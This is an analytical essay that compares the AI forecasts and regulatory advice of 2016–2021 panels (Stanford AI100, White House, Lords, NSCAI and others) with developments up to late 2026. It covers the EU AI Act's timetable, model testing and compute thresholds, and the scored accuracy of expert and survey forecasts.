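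The Lords concluded that "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". They instead proposed a voluntary code for all industries, based on five principles. The first was that people should develop AI for the common good, according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee issues recommendations on AI*, and the last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The Lords' follow-up of December 2020 kept to this position. That year the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, said that Britain needed no AI regulator, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*.

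All this advice assumed that the risks of AI come from its uses and that each use has a regulator. This was partly right. Medical device regulators should still oversee a program that reads medical scans. The Stanford panel, discussing professional licences, imagined a law firm writing an application that gave legal advice, and asked who would then have to pass the bar exam. But in the 2020s millions of people took legal questions to chatbots that no law firm had written. The same chatbots answered medical questions, so no single profession's regulator was in charge of them.

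### Europe's attempt to grade AI by use

The European Union went furthest in turning the advice of this period into law, so it offers the best test. Its expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The requirements were voluntary and so general that they apply as easily to a language model as to a fraud detector. That June the group advised lawmakers to match the strictness of any rules to the risk.

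In a white paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed that an AI system should normally count as high-risk only if both its industry and its particular use were dangerous. Health care would meet the first condition, but a program for booking hospital appointments would not count as high-risk, because a mistake there seldom hurts anyone.

The draft law followed in April 2021. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments. It put heavy duties on listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and light duties on some others, including chatbots. Chatbot makers mainly had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine.

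A system's place in this scheme depended on its "intended purpose", the use its supplier sold it for. A large language model has no single intended purpose. If a small firm had built a recruiting tool on a model rented from a large laboratory, the draft would have required the firm to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen and for a model it could not change. Lawmakers could instead have applied the duties to any model that somebody might use for recruiting, but then every general-purpose model would have been high-risk.

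Stanford's panel had described a very similar problem in 2016. Programmers assemble modern software from components that come from many suppliers and can go into almost any product. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every supplier to the standards of the most critical uses, but unwise to allow unregulated components in those uses. This was the report's most perceptive passage on regulation, but the only remedy it offered was more expertise for regulators.

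The Commission had less excuse than the Stanford panel, because it published its draft eleven months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. National governments began adding clauses on general-purpose AI to the draft in late 2021. The version that became law took shape in 2023, after politicians had seen what ChatGPT could do. The Parliament and the national governments added its separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

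Under that chapter, the maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3 needed, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

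Unlike the rest of the Act, these rules apply to a model whatever it is used for, and the duties depend on its capabilities. A new AI Office in Brussels supervises the models, while national authorities police most uses.

### The timetable in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

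| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | What the amendment did |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Date unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Date unchanged |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Added them |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 December 2027 | Postponed them |
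| High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 | Postponed them |

The rules that lawmakers added last therefore apply 28 months before the rules the Commission first designed the law around. One reason is that the high-risk rules depend on technical standards, which are late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament lists the others as still under development.

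General-purpose models have no official standards, and the European Commission has not yet requested any. Their makers can follow a code of practice instead. The code allowed the makers' legal duties to start on time, but it does not give them the presumption of compliance that official standards would, so they are less certain that they have done enough.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment treats the wrong problem. Raposo writes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. The Stanford panel's warning about detailed rules is consistent with this view. But the high-risk rules have never applied to anyone, so nobody can yet tell whether they would make companies safer or only add paperwork. The missing standards show that the rules were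 hard to write, but this is weaker evidence against grading AI by use than the missing chapter on general-purpose models.

The amendment moved the EU AI Act further from its original design. It gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also added bans that address harms from image generators, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hardly anybody had those harms in mind when the Commission drafted its original list of bans.

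### Testing, thresholds and an accord

Several of the main AI policy tools of 2026 appear in the earlier reports only in undeveloped form, if at all. One is a public body that tests companies' models before release. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre examine their new models for dangers such as cyberattacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). No industry regulator would naturally run such tests, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever industry its maker sells to.

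The proposals in the 2016 White House report partly fit the AI that arrived. In it, the National Science and Technology Council said officials should watch for milestones, and foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later called for standards and independent tests, mainly for AI that the government would use. Neither body proposed giving officials access to a company's general-purpose model before its public release.

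On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing the most advanced models. Two days later Baroness Alexander told the House of Lords that it compelled companies to submit them (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but the framework that followed in August is voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House, and that the government kept the text private, which smaller laboratories disliked. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The Stanford panel had valued transparency because it lets journalists and campaigners act as enforcers, which they cannot do while the text is private.

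The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, added public commitments. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In 2016 the government asked companies to report their progress but had no way to check their reports. Outside auditors could provide that check, although each company will hire its own and the accord is voluntary.

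The companies also have their own rules, usually called safety frameworks. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4 came from it. The White House report of 2016 contained one idea that the companies later took up, the "safety case", which is an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The report pointed out that engineers who build aircraft and power stations know how to make one. Ten years later OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

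Nobody in the period proposed a compute threshold, although Amodei and Hernandez published figures in May 2018 on the largest training runs. A threshold is attractive because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. However, a fixed number goes out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their threshold, would take about 5 × 10²² in December 2026, or 216 times less.

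Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump has since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ and would have missed them. The EU's lower threshold is safer for now, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

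### Advice that lasted

Nearly every panel told governments to hire people who understood AI, and this was their best advice on regulation. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence explained that officials without such knowledge might block a useful system or approve a dangerous one on the maker's word. The White House wanted technical experts in senior posts at every agency that regulated AI products. The Lords worried about the cost to existing regulators and wanted the National Audit Office to advise on funding them. The panels had imagined experts spread among the regulators of particular industries. Governments recruited experts, but the most prominent groups work in central testing bodies.

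The Stanford panel was also right that Congress was unlikely to address AI comprehensively in the near term. Ten years later, Congress still had not done so. The panel also expected the law to vary between jurisdictions, which is half of the eleventh item on the 2026 list. It did not foresee the other half, that governments would come to treat AI rules as a matter of national security. By 2021, Littman and colleagues reported both developments.

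Britain has stayed closest to the 2018 advice and still has no general AI law. One member of the Lords committee, Lord Holmes, came to argue that "right sized regulation" helps innovation, and in June 2026 he secured a debate on legislation that would cover all industries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

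The OECD's international principles of 2019 are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent and secure, and have somebody accountable for it. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from them that June. The OECD principles are not binding, and governments were still looking for a forum to agree on more. In summer 2026 the G7 countries invited AI executives to meet their leaders at Évian, and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a few weeks later, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

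The OECD's definition of AI has had more legal effect than the organization's AI principles. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress put a nearly identical definition in a law that took effect in January 2021. Language models fit this definition badly, since a chatbot mainly produces text and nobody writes down its objectives one by one. In November 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed for implicit objectives, and the EU used almost the same wording in the AI Act. US law kept the older version. When President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence", he did not change the legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

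## What did the reports miss in common, and why?

The OECD changed its definition of AI in 2023 because it had written the 2019 version with a different kind of system in mind. Most of the panels made the same mistake. The table checks six of their texts against the twelve takeaways that Smith lists from the 2026 AI100 report. "Yes" means the panel identified the specific development. "Partly" means it identified half of the development or a much smaller version. "No" means it wrote nothing specific or expected the opposite.

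| Takeaway in 2026 | Stanford 2016 | White House, October 2016 | Asilomar 2017 | Oxford 2018 | Lords 2018 | NSCAI 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaling drove progress | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| 2. Creative work, mathematics and software change | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3. AI transforms science | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| 4. Unprecedented investment in infrastructure | No | No | No | No | No | No |
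| 5. A few American and Chinese organisations dominate | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| 6. Cybersecurity becomes a major risk | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 7. Military AI transforms real wars | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| 8. Recordings lose their value as evidence | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 9. The public has little say | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
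| 10. "Science fiction" risks emerge | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| 11. Rules are fragmented and tied to national security | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| 12. The pace is unprecedented | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The EU and OECD texts are missing because they contain few forecasts. The White House report of December 2016 is missing because it was about jobs, which none of the twelve takeaways covers. The 2026 panel did study AI's effects on work, but Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) calls the evidence "contested".

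Most of the marks follow from the earlier sections, but a few need explaining. The National Science and Technology Council expected AI to play a growing part in both cyberattack and defence, but did not call this a leading danger. The Lords drew on the Oxford report when discussing AI-assisted crime, and expected public debate about the manipulation of data. The Lords and the Stanford panel both wanted the public to discuss AI early, which makes sense only if they thought the public might otherwise be left out. The American commissioners warned of AI-made disinformation and thought the technology moved too fast for a single assessment.

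Recall is the share of the twelve takeaways that a panel foresaw. Sixteen of the 72 marks are "partly", and another grader might mark any of them differently, so the next table gives recall with "partly" counted as zero, as half and as a full mark.

| Text | Yes | Partly | Recall if "partly" counts 0 | Counts ½ | Counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford 2016 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| White House, October 2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
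| Asilomar 2017 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Oxford 2018 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Lords 2018 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| NSCAI 2021 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Only the NSCAI's lead holds under every way of counting. The commission also had the advantages of reporting ten months after GPT-3 appeared and of producing a final report of more than 700 pages, long enough to mention most topics.

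All six "yes" marks are for foreseeing a danger or the concentration of power, and each went to a group that had met to discuss that kind of subject. No panel earned a "yes" for foreseeing what AI would become good at, how it would gain those abilities or what it would cost.

The five texts that came out before GPT-3 get no credit for scaling, science or infrastructure. Missing scaling and missing infrastructure were largely one mistake, because scaling gave companies their reason to build enormous data centres. A panel that did not expect scaling had little reason to expect the data centres. General-purpose models also brought most of the progress in software and much of the progress in mathematics, so the recall figures count one error several times. Science is a partly separate case, because AlphaFold 2 was a specialised system. The National Academies and Brockmann and colleagues did expect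 AI to speed up biology.

### What AI researchers forecast on their own

In 2016, while Stanford's panel was at work, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about 350 answered. They responded individually, without having to persuade colleagues, agree on a text or reassure the public. If they made the same errors as the panels, the committee format did not cause those errors.

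AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for an even chance was 2056, which was 40 years away. But when AI Impacts asked how likely such machines were within 40 years, the median answer was 30 per cent rather than 50, so the wording of the question affected the answer.

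The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. For each one, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that the task was feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In February 2023 Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked which milestones AI had reached.

| Milestone | 10 per cent chance by | Even chance by | Reached by February 2023? |
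|---|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 2019 | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2021 | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2021 | 2026 | Yes |
| Win at the computer game StarCraft | 2018 | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2018 | 2021–22 | No |
| Devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2026 | 2066 | No |

Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones (plausibly 7 to 15), and that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27; Levermore gives both figures) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had judged the overall pace of progress about right.

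The score is sensitive to single judgements. Levermore first published it as 0.19, then changed the verdicts on two milestones, StarCraft and whether a program could explain how it plays a game. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the forecast was 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is reached. The forecast for the explanation milestone was 10 per cent, so counting it as reached raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 milestones.

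The researchers' score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks. They did better than the 0.26 that a forecaster would have scored by assuming no change and giving every milestone a 10 per cent chance. But giving every milestone 28 per cent, the researchers' own average, would have scored 0.22 without any knowledge of which milestones were easier. Levermore concluded that the researchers had a fair idea of which areas would advance fastest, because a shuffled version of their forecasts scored 0.31. The shuffled forecasts were easy to beat, though, since shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong milestones. On the other hand, Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which probably made the researchers look worse than they were.

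Levermore concludes that AI moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Six milestones with a rounded forecast of 10 per cent had happened, and five of those involved language or code. Four with an even chance had not happened; three were games and the other was folding laundry. Stanford's panel made much the same error, except that it overestimated progress in driving rather than games.

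There seems to have been no full rescoring since 2023, though Levermore pointed out that another five years would give about twice the data. The results of 2026 fit the pattern in one respect. The median date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of producing publishable theorems was 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, so a strict grader might still not count it as met.

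### Forecasters with more evidence

Later forecasters knew about scaling, but most still underestimated progress. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They expected the best model to get 12.7 per cent right by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A Google model reached 50 per cent. In a second contest the forecasters' predictions were again too low, and those of AI experts were lower still.

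Progress in mathematics also surprised the researchers themselves. In December 2024, more than 1,000 who had published at top conferences answered another survey. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

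Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results support Todd's own argument, made in March 2025, that general AI might arrive by 2030, but Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best model had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

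Not every forecast was too slow. The scenario *AI 2027* described an extremely fast path to superintelligence. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

Forecasts about 2025 have the most encouraging record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and mostly worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

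| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

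The forecasters were good at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead, apart from Cybench, and much worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its system. The median probabilities for the three were 60, 65 and 30 per cent, with 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

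The annual *State of AI Report* has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them a year later. By its own count, 33 of its 69 graded forecasts were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Its forecasts from 2018 to 2020, when the later panels were at work, did slightly better, with 12 hits, 3 partial hits and 7 misses.

These results need some caution because Benaich (2026) states in *The State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, and he and his colleagues grade their own predictions. They publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute it. They did best on what companies would do (75 per cent, counting partial hits as half) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38 per cent each). Many of the misses were early rather than mistaken. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become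 an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The 2016 panels would have benefited from a similar exercise, since a one-year forecast that proves wrong can be corrected the next year.

### Which explanations fit?

The largest shared error was expecting too little of language and too much of games, driving and robots. Researchers working alone made the same error, so an explanation that applies only to committees cannot account for it. Both groups seem to have judged AI's future by its latest successes, which in 2016 were labelling photographs, playing games and driving on quiet roads. Researchers answered the survey soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they predicted early dates for games.

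Extending a trend is still a good method when the trend has been measured. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, and the forecasters in Epoch AI's review did well where a benchmark had a history of scores. Some of those who guessed too low on Cybench had relied on how hard the test sounded instead of on its past results. In 2016 nobody had a measured trend for general ability, so the panels extrapolated from their impressions of progress.

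Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can still miss an acceleration. Many of the forecasters expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Todd admits to a similar mistake, having assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Todd also misread benchmark progress. When models improve at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as one from 10 to 20, so a breakthrough can be closer than low scores suggest. That may be why forecasters in 2021 thought a score of 20 per cent on MATH so unlikely.

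Drafting by consensus also led reports to leave out less likely possibilities. The researchers in the survey gave AI a 10 per cent chance of proving important new theorems by 2026 and an even chance of writing good code by then. Stanford's panel, working in the same year and looking ahead to 2030, listed neither among the things AI might do. The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered extreme, and the organisers at Asilomar kept only statements with 90 per cent support. Neither method had a way to record a 10 per cent chance, as a survey does. The Stanford panel's focus on city life may also partly explain why it left out mathematics, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving out software, which every city's businesses use.

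Some of the panels plainly wanted to calm people, but this probably affected their wording, such as the White House's "very unlikely", more than their beliefs. Stanford's panel feared that alarm would hold back useful technology, and the White House told the public that long-term fears should hardly affect policy. The survey's respondents, who had no audience to calm, put human-level AI in 2056, twenty years after the end of the White House's period, so officials seem to have reported what researchers believed. The Oxford and Asilomar groups had no wish to reassure anyone either, and they also missed scaling.

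Different participants would not clearly have made the reports more accurate, because outsiders have no clear advantage over insiders in forecasting AI. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison but better in Steinhardt's contests. Stanford University presented the "insider's" perspective of AI100's panels as one of the study's strengths in 2021, while Wooldridge asked in a November 2026 talk why insiders underestimated scaling. Including people from the leading laboratories did not help at Puerto Rico or Oxford either.

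A group's membership may have affected how well it foresaw who would hold power. The NSCAI was the only group to foresee clearly that a few organisations would dominate, and several of its members came from large technology companies and knew what big computing systems cost. But this is a single case, and the commissioners also had more time and staff than anyone else.

Scope explains most of the misses on war and security. Stanford's panel left out military uses because it was writing about a city, whereas Congress told the NSCAI to write about national security. The Oxford workshop dealt with misuse, and its report scores 2½ out of 3 on the takeaways closest to that subject (cybersecurity, military AI and faked recordings). Organisers therefore determine much of a panel's recall when they choose its subject. But every panel's subject included how AI would progress, so scope cannot explain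 why they missed scaling.

The lack of probabilities and revision dates made the errors last longer but did not cause them, because the survey gave probabilities and was still wrong about language. AI Impacts reran the survey in 2022 and 2023, and the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two, so anyone following it could see that opinion had shifted. The White House report set no date for reviewing its "very unlikely" judgment, and a new administration took office three months later. The Lords published a follow-up seven months after GPT-3, but it kept to the old advice.

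The evidence therefore suggests that the panels made the same errors about what AI would be able to do mainly because they extrapolated from recent successes without a measured curve to check against. It also suggests that the gaps on war and security came mainly from the reports' scope, and that consensus was one reason the less likely outcomes disappeared. There is little evidence that a wish to reassure people, or the choice of members, changed what the panels believed about the technology.

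### Practices meant to do better

Several groups now forecast in ways that address some of these faults. The simplest way is to ask the same questions repeatedly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion or in who answered.

Repeating a survey question also repeats its faults. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The second should follow closely from the first, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The numbers also need processing before use. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a probability curve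 to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys and includes the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that because the same people answer each time, researchers can see who changes their mind and whether the change was justified. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute has begun to repeat old questions, including one from the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

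This method has not yet produced accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026. According to Todd, the best score was already 53 per cent at the end of 2025. But this error came to light within weeks, whereas it took years to show that the Stanford panel was wrong about driving.

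Published resolution criteria state in advance what will count as a yes. The *State of AI Report* requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and its staff never edit a prediction after publication. Even careful criteria can fail when they depend on what others do. The 2025 survey's question about persuasion could not be answered because OpenAI removed the category it referred to.

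The Delphi method aims to keep the benefits of a committee without its social pressure. Over several rounds, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future between 2014 and 2024. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating, but the rounds still push people towards agreement, so a Delphi panel should publish the spread of answers as well as the middle one.

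Current commissions use some of these practices. AI100 has standing questions and looks back at earlier predictions, but its twelve takeaways of 2026 contain no probabilities or dated forecasts. The closest is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues, which is too vague to grade. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel also thinks that progress will come less from size and more from better algorithms and longer reasoning, but this prediction has no date either.

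The United Nations plans to report on AI more often. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July, with updates and short briefs to follow during the year. This is an improvement on five years between reports, which is too long for a field in which the best models can change in a month. The panel's mandate is also to record both where scientists agree and where they disagree, which should preserve the minority opinions that the Asilomar procedure filtered out.

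A report that records a disagreement needs only a small further step to make a forecast that someone will grade. The AI100 panel, for example, thought that scaling was running into limits. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year. The panel could have given a probability that the rise would fall below 10 points a year by the end of 2028, named Epoch AI's published figures as the test, and asked the standing committee to announce the result in January 2029.
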